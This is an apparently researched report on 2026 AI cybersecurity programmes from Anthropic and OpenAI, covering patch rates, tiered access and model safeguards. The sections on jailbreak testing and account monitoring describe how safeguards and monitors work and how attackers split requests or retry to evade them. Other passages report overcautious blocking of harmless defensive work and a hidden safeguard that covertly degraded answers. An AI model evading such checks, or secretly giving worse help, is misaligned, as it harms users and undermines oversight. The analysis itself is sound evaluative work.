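Finding a flaw only protects people once someone repairs it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), an Italian news article, reports that developers had released over 9,300 patches by October, equal to about 7% of the combined total of 134,500 vulnerabilities.

The true share is probably higher. Fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way. The flaws found by the others count in the total, but any repairs they made do not. If the organisations that gave patch numbers had found half of all the flaws, they would have fixed about 14% of their own. A single patch can also repair several flaws.

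Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public records of its open-source scans in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He examined them again in November in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date and type of flaw | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
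|---|---|---|---|
| May: serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| October: verified flaws from the partner survey and Anthropic's scans | At least 134,500 | Over 9,300 | About 7% |
| November: all possible flaws from Anthropic's scans, including unchecked ones | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The shares fall so steeply mainly because each row counts something different. The November total includes thousands of findings that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers, who therefore could not fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts about 5,080 flaws in the public record that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of them.

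Even that figure is uncertain. In September, Garrity noticed that Anthropic claimed 421 patched findings on one page but listed only 202 in its detailed record. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, but Garrity worked from Anthropic's own data, and his result fits what the independent firms had found in May.

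Repairs are slow partly because a person has to reproduce each flaw, check whether anyone has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By October the company's scans had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Businesses repairing their own code can move faster. Anthropic said customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

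Delay causes its own problems. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some of the checking was wasted. More seriously, the head start has failed for any flaw that is still open when attackers get a comparable model.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

The critics also complained that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to promote itself. In April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes with Anthropic and introduced its own model for cybersecurity research the following month. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert without that rivalry, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to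 trust it.

Defenders of the announcement pointed to the flaws the model had found. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, called the model by far the best automated system for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The programme disclosed that he also advises Anthropic. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, said he had spoken to one of the original developers of the software with the 27-year-old flaw, who was stunned into silence because everyone had assumed the code was secure.

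Finding an old flaw is impressive, but it doesn't show that only Mythos Preview could have found it. Mozilla's results are closer to a comparison. Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But the two models examined different versions of the browser, and the comparison doesn't include models from other companies.

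The security company XBOW compared Mythos Preview with other developers' models and called it a significant step up on a test of attacks on websites. Mythos Preview also did better than its rivals in British government tests. R&D World concluded that the model's abilities seemed genuine but that Anthropic might have overstated how new and dangerous they were.

Schneier has a stronger case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and said they could not exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview. Anthropic justified withholding the model by citing this difference, which has some support from outside the company. Its widely reported claim about thousands of hidden flaws depends much more on its own word.

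His complaint about secrecy is harder to settle. Security researchers usually wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, before publishing the details. Anthropic followed this custom, so it had a good reason to say little in April and May. That reason weakened over time, yet by November Anthropic had made public only 19% of its 37,966 findings, largely because it could not check them fast enough.

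Garrity shares some of Schneier's doubts, although he considers AI valuable for finding vulnerabilities. By November VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. The small share suggests that the project had changed the public record less than its launch implied. The low number of exploited flaws is ambiguous, because attackers should not be able to exploit a flaw that defenders fix in time.

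### The Anthropic Cyber Mission

On 8 October Anthropic announced the Cyber Mission, a long-term programme to address the problem of repairing flaws. Glasswing's partners had found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The programme began with critical infrastructure and open-source software, where defenders have long been short of staff and money.

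To help secure critical infrastructure, Anthropic offered its models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists 11 companies that would take part, including the industrial security specialists Dragos and Nozomi Networks. Anthropic said it had already offered models and technical help to more than half of the US states. It acknowledged that AI cannot solve many of the problems in defending power and water systems, and planned to start with a small group to learn what worked.

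Anthropic launched a free service for open-source projects called OSS Scanner. Maintainers who sign up get regular scans, and each report explains a flaw, demonstrates it and suggests a patch. Anthropic sends the reports without human review, so they arrive sooner, but some may be wrong. Several projects had asked for this. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything the model had found.

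The service removes Anthropic's bottleneck by leaving the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, which much other software uses to transfer data. On 6 November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He found that 19 of those 34 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Curl may be an unusually hard case, but on those figures Stenberg had to read more than two reports for each real flaw. Anthropic was claiming at the time that 94.2% of its findings were genuine.

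## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under different safeguards

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited who could use a dangerous model. Two months later, on 9 June 2026, it released an equally capable model to everyone but limited what most people could do with it. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards against hacking, biological misuse and copying. Glasswing's members received the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted. For either version, customers pay $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

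Anthropic released Fable 5 sooner than its earlier statements had suggested. On 2 June it repeated that, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards for a general release. A week later, it said its new safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic may have finished its own tests in between, but Britain's AISI was still testing the safeguards when Fable 5 came out.

### How Fable handles a request

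Suppose a programmer asks Fable whether an attacker could use a flaw in a video player to take over a computer. A program called a probe screens every conversation by checking Fable's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, for patterns associated with hacking. If the probe flags a conversation, a second AI model reads it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request.

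What the programmer sees next depends on how they reached Fable, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. In Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the programmer sees a notice about the switch. A company using the API gets only a message giving the type of refusal by default, but it can choose to have Opus answer automatically.

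Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal. The fallback is also meant to be safe, because Opus is less capable at hacking. It removes most of the new model's advantage in hacking, but an attacker can still get some help from Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

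The safeguards for biology and chemistry are broader and send most requests in these subjects, including harmless ones, to Opus. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each on a separate team with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such an expert produced better plans than all three teams with one. Reviewers estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

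The result suggests that the model can make up for a missing specialist, which could also help people who want to create a new disease. Six teams are too few to prove much, though, and their work was defensive. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons, but less clearly than earlier models had.

Fable's classifiers also look for distillation and send suspected attempts to Opus.

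### How hard the safeguards are to break

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets them past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. Before the launch, it had several groups look for them.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
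| Private competition | 2,000 submissions | None |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on creating ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier method | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

None of the groups found a universal jailbreak. But people in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's, and they could not automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked. Real attackers could automate theirs through the API. AISI's result is more informative because AISI tested the final version of Fable's safeguards. AISI was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model.

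Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not claim that they were unbreakable. It planned to fix any universal jailbreak that became public. It aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it would notice attackers before they did much harm.

The safeguards can also be slow to respond. In a test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for the Chrome browser, but only after 27 turns on average. An attacker could keep whatever the model had produced by then.

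In another test, Anthropic used an AI attacker that could break a job into small pieces and start again whenever it was blocked. The attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for the older Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards are stronger than those on earlier models. It also means that users whom Fable redirects to Opus could probably still get help with simple hacking.

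These safeguards don't help if someone steals the weights, because the classifiers are programs separate from the model. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance through theft.

### Thirty days of records

A classifier may miss an attack spread over many conversations. An attacker might ask how a company's login page works in one conversation and how to hide a program from antivirus software in another, and each request could pass as ordinary work. Anthropic needs records of earlier requests to find such patterns.

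Anthropic therefore requires 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including use by businesses that reach the models through another company's cloud service. It promised not to train models on the records, to log every time an employee views them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. It also uses the records to find requests that the classifiers flagged by mistake.

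Data retention is a problem for a hospital or law firm that has promised to keep its clients' information private, and open weights would avoid it. Anthropic exempts certain organisations from retention and has been preparing a way for eligible companies to store the records in cloud systems they control.

### Harmless work that the safeguards catch

Anthropic said it had made the safeguards stricter than it would like to release Fable sooner. It expected them to frustrate some users and promised to make them more precise. It said the safeguards caused a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

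Most of those sessions were probably harmless. Suppose Fable has a million sessions, 1,000 of which involve real attackers, and the safeguards flag 40,000. Even if the safeguards catch every attacker, 39,000 of the flagged sessions, or 97.5%, belong to innocent people. Those people still get an answer from Opus, which is better than a refusal, but they don't get the model they are paying for.

Fallback rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the user. Someone who uses Fable to write reports may never see a fallback, while a biologist may see one most of the time. Programmers fall in between, depending on their work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, Fable scored 95% and Mythos 95.5%, so the safeguards made almost no difference to the score.

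The safeguards mattered much more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model does by typing commands. Fable's attempts triggered a fallback 20.9% of the time, and Opus finished those tasks. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos and 82.7% for Opus, so the safeguards removed about 70% of its advantage over the older model. Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable score for a third test, in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, because the classifiers block that kind of work.

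ALICE, another firm that tested the safeguards, could not get a model to complete any of the attacks it was given, but found that the classifiers treated borderline requests inconsistently.

### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable also had a different kind of safeguard for requests about building advanced AI, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a large model on many computers at once. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said that Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and that the safeguard would not be visible to the user.

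Anthropic listed three ways of doing this: altering the user's request before it reached the model, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, or making a small change to the model's weights. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company said it added the new safeguard to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate protections. The safeguard would also protect Anthropic from competition, and the safeguard alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

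Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard only in a 319-page document, and it would not tell individual users when they were affected. Willison objected to a model that secretly gave worse answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, called the limits on Fable's users unprecedented.

After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic changed course within days. It revised the system card on 11 June, and flagged requests about AI development began to go to Opus with a notice, like those about hacking. API users would be told why a request was refused. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. The company said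 it could aim a hidden one more narrowly.

Attackers can learn what to avoid from every visible block, but hiding the blocks also hides mistakes. An engineer who got a poor chip design from Fable could not tell whether the model was bad at chips, the question was unclear, or the safeguard had interfered. They would have no reason to report an error, so Anthropic would hear little about the harmless work the safeguard was spoiling. Researchers measuring what Fable can do would have the same problem, since a low score might reflect the safeguard and not the model. With a visible fallback, users at least know to try another tool.

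### The Cyber Verification Program

Many security professionals need the kind of help that Fable blocks. When Anthropic launched Fable, it directed them to its Cyber Verification Program, which at the time eased the hacking safeguards only on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models to the program.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and later restored them. On 1 September, it replaced them with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) again describes as one model with two levels of safeguards.

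On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers of access. All three include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Most of the details below come from Anthropic's page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
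|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Security testing firms, and teams that attack their own organisation's systems to test them | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks |
| What they may do | Investigate break-ins, analyse malicious software, and find and confirm flaws | Also write exploits and carry out authorised penetration tests | Also test critical systems and research the most severe techniques |
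| What stays blocked | Most offensive work | Deploying ransomware, damaging physical systems and testing high-risk safety systems | Fewest blocks, but the general bans still apply |
| Main security conditions | A second login check besides a password, and frequent replacement of API keys | Stronger login checks, company devices, limits on network connections and background checks | The same, plus a single company login and centrally managed devices with protection against malicious software |
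| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews, and target time | Anthropic, two days | Anthropic, two weeks | Anthropic with the US government, no target |

An API key is a password that a company's software uses to reach the model. Anyone who steals one can use the model as if they were the company, so Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, members must also stop using long-lived keys and adopt login checks that a fake website cannot easily intercept.

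Nobody in any tier may use the models for extortion, election interference, destroying data or devices on a large scale, attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, or damage in the physical world. The programme changes only the safeguards against hacking, so a security researcher with Specialized Access still can't get Fable's help with most biology questions.

Anthropic also restricts the work approved firms do for clients. A testing firm needs separate approval to use the models on a customer's systems, and usually only the firm's staff may question the model, while the customer receives a finished report. Some firms can sell defensive products built on the models, but not products that let customers give the model their own instructions. Otherwise, one approved firm could pass its access on to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked.

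Under the programme, access to Mythos no longer means access to all its hacking abilities. In April, only organisations that secured some of the world's most important software could use a Mythos model. By late 2026, an independent researcher with a paid subscription could apply with a passport or other photo ID, a description of their work and perhaps a live selfie, but would get Mythos with most of the hacking safeguards still on. Under Glasswing, Anthropic limited who could use the hacking abilities by limiting who could use the model. It now lets far more people use the model and relies on the tiers to control those abilities.

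### Fifty attempts at each level

Anthropic checked whether the tiers worked by testing Claude Opus 5.5, which it had released in September, on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The company chose 10 challenges and ran each five times at each level of access, for 50 trials per level. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results.

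| Level of access | Trials blocked | Trials that succeeded | Trials that failed without a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 | 0 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 16 |

Without safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat. This figure is used here as a proxy for Specialized Access. With Red Team Access, the model succeeded in 34 of 50 trials, or 68%, so the safeguards do not seem to reduce an approved testing team's success rate on this kind of work. The model failed the other 16 trials because it wasn't capable enough.

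In the first row, the public safeguards detected every operation immediately, compared with Fable's average of 27 turns in the Chrome test. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and tasks were different. An operation is also easier to detect when its purpose is explicit from the start than when an attacker has split it into innocent-looking pieces.

Defense Access is harder to judge. Its members are not supposed to carry out attacks, so the 46 blocks are mostly what Anthropic wanted. The safeguards failed in the four trials that were not blocked, and the model completed the operation in all four.

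How much this matters depends on whether all four successes came from the same challenge, which the totals don't show. If they did, the classifiers miss a particular kind of attack, and Anthropic could try to fix that. If they came from four different challenges, blocking depends partly on luck, and an attacker could keep trying. With a 4 in 50 chance each time, ten independent attempts would give about a 57% chance of at least one success. But about nine blocked attacks from one account should attract attention, which is another reason Anthropic insists on keeping records.

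A blocked trial can also be partly successful, because the model may have found a way into the first machine before the classifiers stopped it. The count of 46 includes any such trials.

All the challenges in the test are attacks, so they cannot show how often Defense Access interrupts harmless work such as analysing malicious software or confirming a flaw, which is what most members joined to do. Anthropic warns members to expect some wrongful blocks. A fair test of this would use ordinary defensive tasks and count how many the safeguards stopped.

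It also does not distinguish between the top two tiers, because nothing was blocked even under Red Team Access. Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for work on systems such as power grids, and says it will block Red Team members who try to deploy ransomware or damage physical equipment. None of the 10 challenges seems to have triggered those blocks.

### Who gets in

According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could share advanced hacking abilities safely with more defenders. The trials don't fully support that conclusion. They show that the software applies the right blocks to each tier, but the tiers were assigned in advance, so the trials didn't test whether Anthropic puts the right people in each tier or whether those people keep their accounts secure.

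The question matters most for Red Team Access. The safeguards blocked none of the 50 attacks, so they would not have stopped a criminal with the same access from carrying them out. Most of the protection has to come from checking applicants and monitoring what they do once they have access.

Anthropic asks for evidence of real security work. An established testing firm can be considered if it has recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability listed in the main public catalogue. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a document or reference from recent work. A company's own team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

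These checks should keep out casual criminals and people with stolen identities. A patient government could probably pass them by setting up a front company, hiring two certified testers and waiting a year. It would then have to avoid suspicion while using the model, and it could have no more than 75 users. The security conditions are weaker than they look, because applicants attest that they meet them and Anthropic's page describes no routine inspection.

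The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page also explains why the company might turn down a genuine organisation. Anthropic considers the laws where the applicant operates, including the risk that a government could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because they might use the abilities for other purposes. These concerns are sensible but leave a lot to judgement, and an honest security firm may have no way to satisfy Anthropic if the problem is its country's laws.

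Anthropic moved Glasswing's members straight into Specialized Access for the models they were already using, without the new review. Yet it tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for that tier. The importance of the members' software is a good reason to help them find flaws, but it doesn't mean that they all need a model with the fewest blocks, or that they can keep out unauthorised users like those in April.

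Applicants who fail can try again after seven days and keep using the public models in the meantime. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A testing firm whose rival has Red Team Access can lose a contract if its own review takes longer than the two-week target.

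## OpenAI's trusted access: verified users get a more permissive model

Anthropic first gave a model to a few important organisations and later let more people use it. OpenAI started with a model that was already public. In February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let people who proved their identity do more security work with that model. It later added models trained to refuse less, and was more selective about who could use them.

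### Proving who you are

The programme started alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had trained it to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and ran classifiers to detect signs of hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that suspicious traffic went to GPT-5.2, an older model that was worse at hacking. At first the checks mostly applied to whole accounts, so a programmer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the new model until they joined the programme.

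Security requests are often dual use, so access under the scheme described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) depends on who is asking. According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals send a photo of a government-issued identity document, which the company Persona processes. Businesses ask their OpenAI representative to give a whole team access. Researchers who wanted a still more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only scheme.

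Verified users still had to follow OpenAI's rules, which ban stealing data, creating or spreading malicious software, and testing systems without permission. OpenAI hoped very few people would need to join, because it was still making its classifiers more precise. It also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work. It expected many models with similar abilities, some with open weights, to appear soon, and wanted defenders to start using its own models before they did.

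A passport check confirms who a user is, but not why they want an exploit. It should still deter criminals who would rather stay anonymous, and it makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

### Three Cyber models in four months

| Date in 2026 | What trusted users got | What it allowed beyond the public model | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer interruptions | Security work that might otherwise go to GPT-5.2 | People who verified their identity, and businesses on request |
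| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | More security work without refusals, including analysis of software without its source code | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Penetration tests and other authorised attacks | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Exploits that confirm whether a flaw is real | Approved individuals and organisations |
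| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Chains of exploits, ways past a login and other advanced techniques | Those with separate approval |

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Willison thought it was OpenAI's response to Mythos and found the announcement hard to follow. OpenAI had further trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less. It could also examine compiled programs without their source code, which helps with analyzing malicious software because its makers don't share the code.

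OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those figures cover the whole programme, including people who got only a public model with fewer interruptions. OpenAI's announcements of the three Cyber models don't give user numbers for any of them.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up to the programme. Eight were banks or investment firms. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

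GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI meant it to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5, not much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with a published flaw in React, software that many websites use. When a user asked for a working exploit, the public model declined and offered to write a program that checks for the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

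The user then asked for an attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and used it to break into the test server.

In OpenAI's example, the user never says who owns the website, so the model has no way to determine whether the owner has agreed. OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring its users, as Anthropic does with Red Team Access.

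OpenAI also has to make sure that the person using an account is the one it verified. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts with logins that a fake website cannot capture. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection. In August, OpenAI told all individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices needed to log in, from 1 September.

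### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August OpenAI split trusted access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. With Daybreak Blue, defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest public model, without the separate programs that block hacking requests. Sol still refuses some of these requests because of its training. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at tasks such as finding zero-days. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page says members need separate approval for it.

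OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as combining exploits or getting past a login. Sol through Blue completed 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures how often a model complies with a request, not how well its exploits work.

The first two figures greatly understate Blue's usefulness because OpenAI chose requests that Blue is not meant to cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on simpler work, Blue raised Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, and from 8% to 66% for red teaming (simulated attacks). Blue lets defenders find, confirm and repair flaws, which is what most of them need to do.

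In one of the example requests, OpenAI asked each model for a program that reads a Mac user's saved browser cookies without triggering the system's password prompts. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who copies them may get into an account without a password. The public Sol, Sol through Blue and even GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. In February, OpenAI had described requests to steal login details as clearly malicious. Red teams have to imitate thieves, but a criminal with Red access would get the same program.

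GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one test of turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did better on a harder test when each model was limited to 300 turns. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. OpenAI rated both models High, below its top level, Critical.

OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google repaired the one that OpenAI describes in detail. OpenAI says the model also found over 400 flaws that could give an attacker more control of a machine, all in the core of a popular operating system. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, a customer quoted in OpenAI's own announcement, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks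 of occasional effort.

Members of both tiers accept monitoring, limits on what they may use the models for, and legal statements about their work. In April, OpenAI had already warned that people might not get the permissive models if they used zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. It was especially wary of customers who reach its models through another company's service, because it knows less about who they are and what they are doing.

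OpenAI also worries about what a permissive model might do without being asked. It urges members who use Codex, its programming tool, to turn on a mode that has a separate check review risky actions before the model takes them. Membership does not require this, which seems lax for a model that will attack live systems.

### How the public GPT-5.6 models decide what to block

People without trusted access get GPT-5.6 with several layers of safeguards. OpenAI released three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, after a preview that needed the US government's approval.

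OpenAI checks conversations with Sol in two stages. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biology, chemistry or hacking, such as a request to write an exploit. It detects only the subject, so it would flag a student revising for an exam as well as a criminal. Flagged text goes to a slower reasoning model, which compares Sol's answer with a list of dangerous kinds of help and determines whether to block it. This saves computing because the reasoning model reads only flagged text.

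Sol and Terra have an additional monitor that tracks the numbers inside the model while it writes, much as Anthropic's probe does in Fable. If the monitor detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until the reasoning model has checked it. The answer then either continues or is blocked. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article on DeepLearning.AI, adds that a user's behaviour can lead to an automated review of their other conversations, and sometimes to a review by a person.

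OpenAI reviews accounts to catch attackers who split a job into innocent-looking pieces. It looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. It can then watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocks, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban them. A business that builds a product on the API can label each request by user, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of cutting off the whole product.

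OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than earlier models' safeguards did (OpenAI does not say how much of it came from people with bad intentions). It admitted that honest users would notice. In ChatGPT and Codex, they could choose to resend a blocked request to a less capable model, where previously the switch to GPT-5.2 had been automatic. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies' models were often refusing requests from many defenders. Daybreak Blue was partly meant to relieve defenders of blocks that OpenAI itself had tightened.

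### "Who gets to defend themselves"

In its April announcement, OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which sounded like a criticism of Project Glasswing. It wanted to avoid arbitrary choices by using clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate these over time. It meant small defenders to benefit as well as large ones.

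The basic level of trusted access comes close to this. A freelance researcher can apply without knowing anyone at OpenAI or looking after important software. Under Glasswing, neither a personal contact nor responsibility for such software would have been enough to apply. OpenAI still sets the criteria and runs the check, but it doesn't have to judge whether each person's work matters.

The principle fits the Cyber models much less well. OpenAI announced the principle in the same post as GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it gave only to vetted users. It then offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, so it was deciding whose defence mattered most, as Anthropic had. Its August announcement describes the kind of work that Red is for, but not the evidence an applicant must provide. Anthropic's October page for applicants gives more detail on the evidence, including the age of a firm's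 business registration. OpenAI has also said it is restricting access for high-risk organisations and places, which will shut out some honest defenders because of where they live.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It said in April that models trained to be more permissive needed tighter controls, and it would be reckless to give GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone who can prove their identity. Restricting access still means that OpenAI decides which defenders get the strongest of these tools. Its principle is a reason to keep the basic tier widely available, but it is misleading as a description of the whole programme.

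### Astra: the first model at the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra reached that level.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

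OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and some common tools, and supervised it without giving hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

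The security company Irregular found less to worry about. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The tests covered different systems, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that Astra is nearer the boundary than "Critical" implies, and that OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

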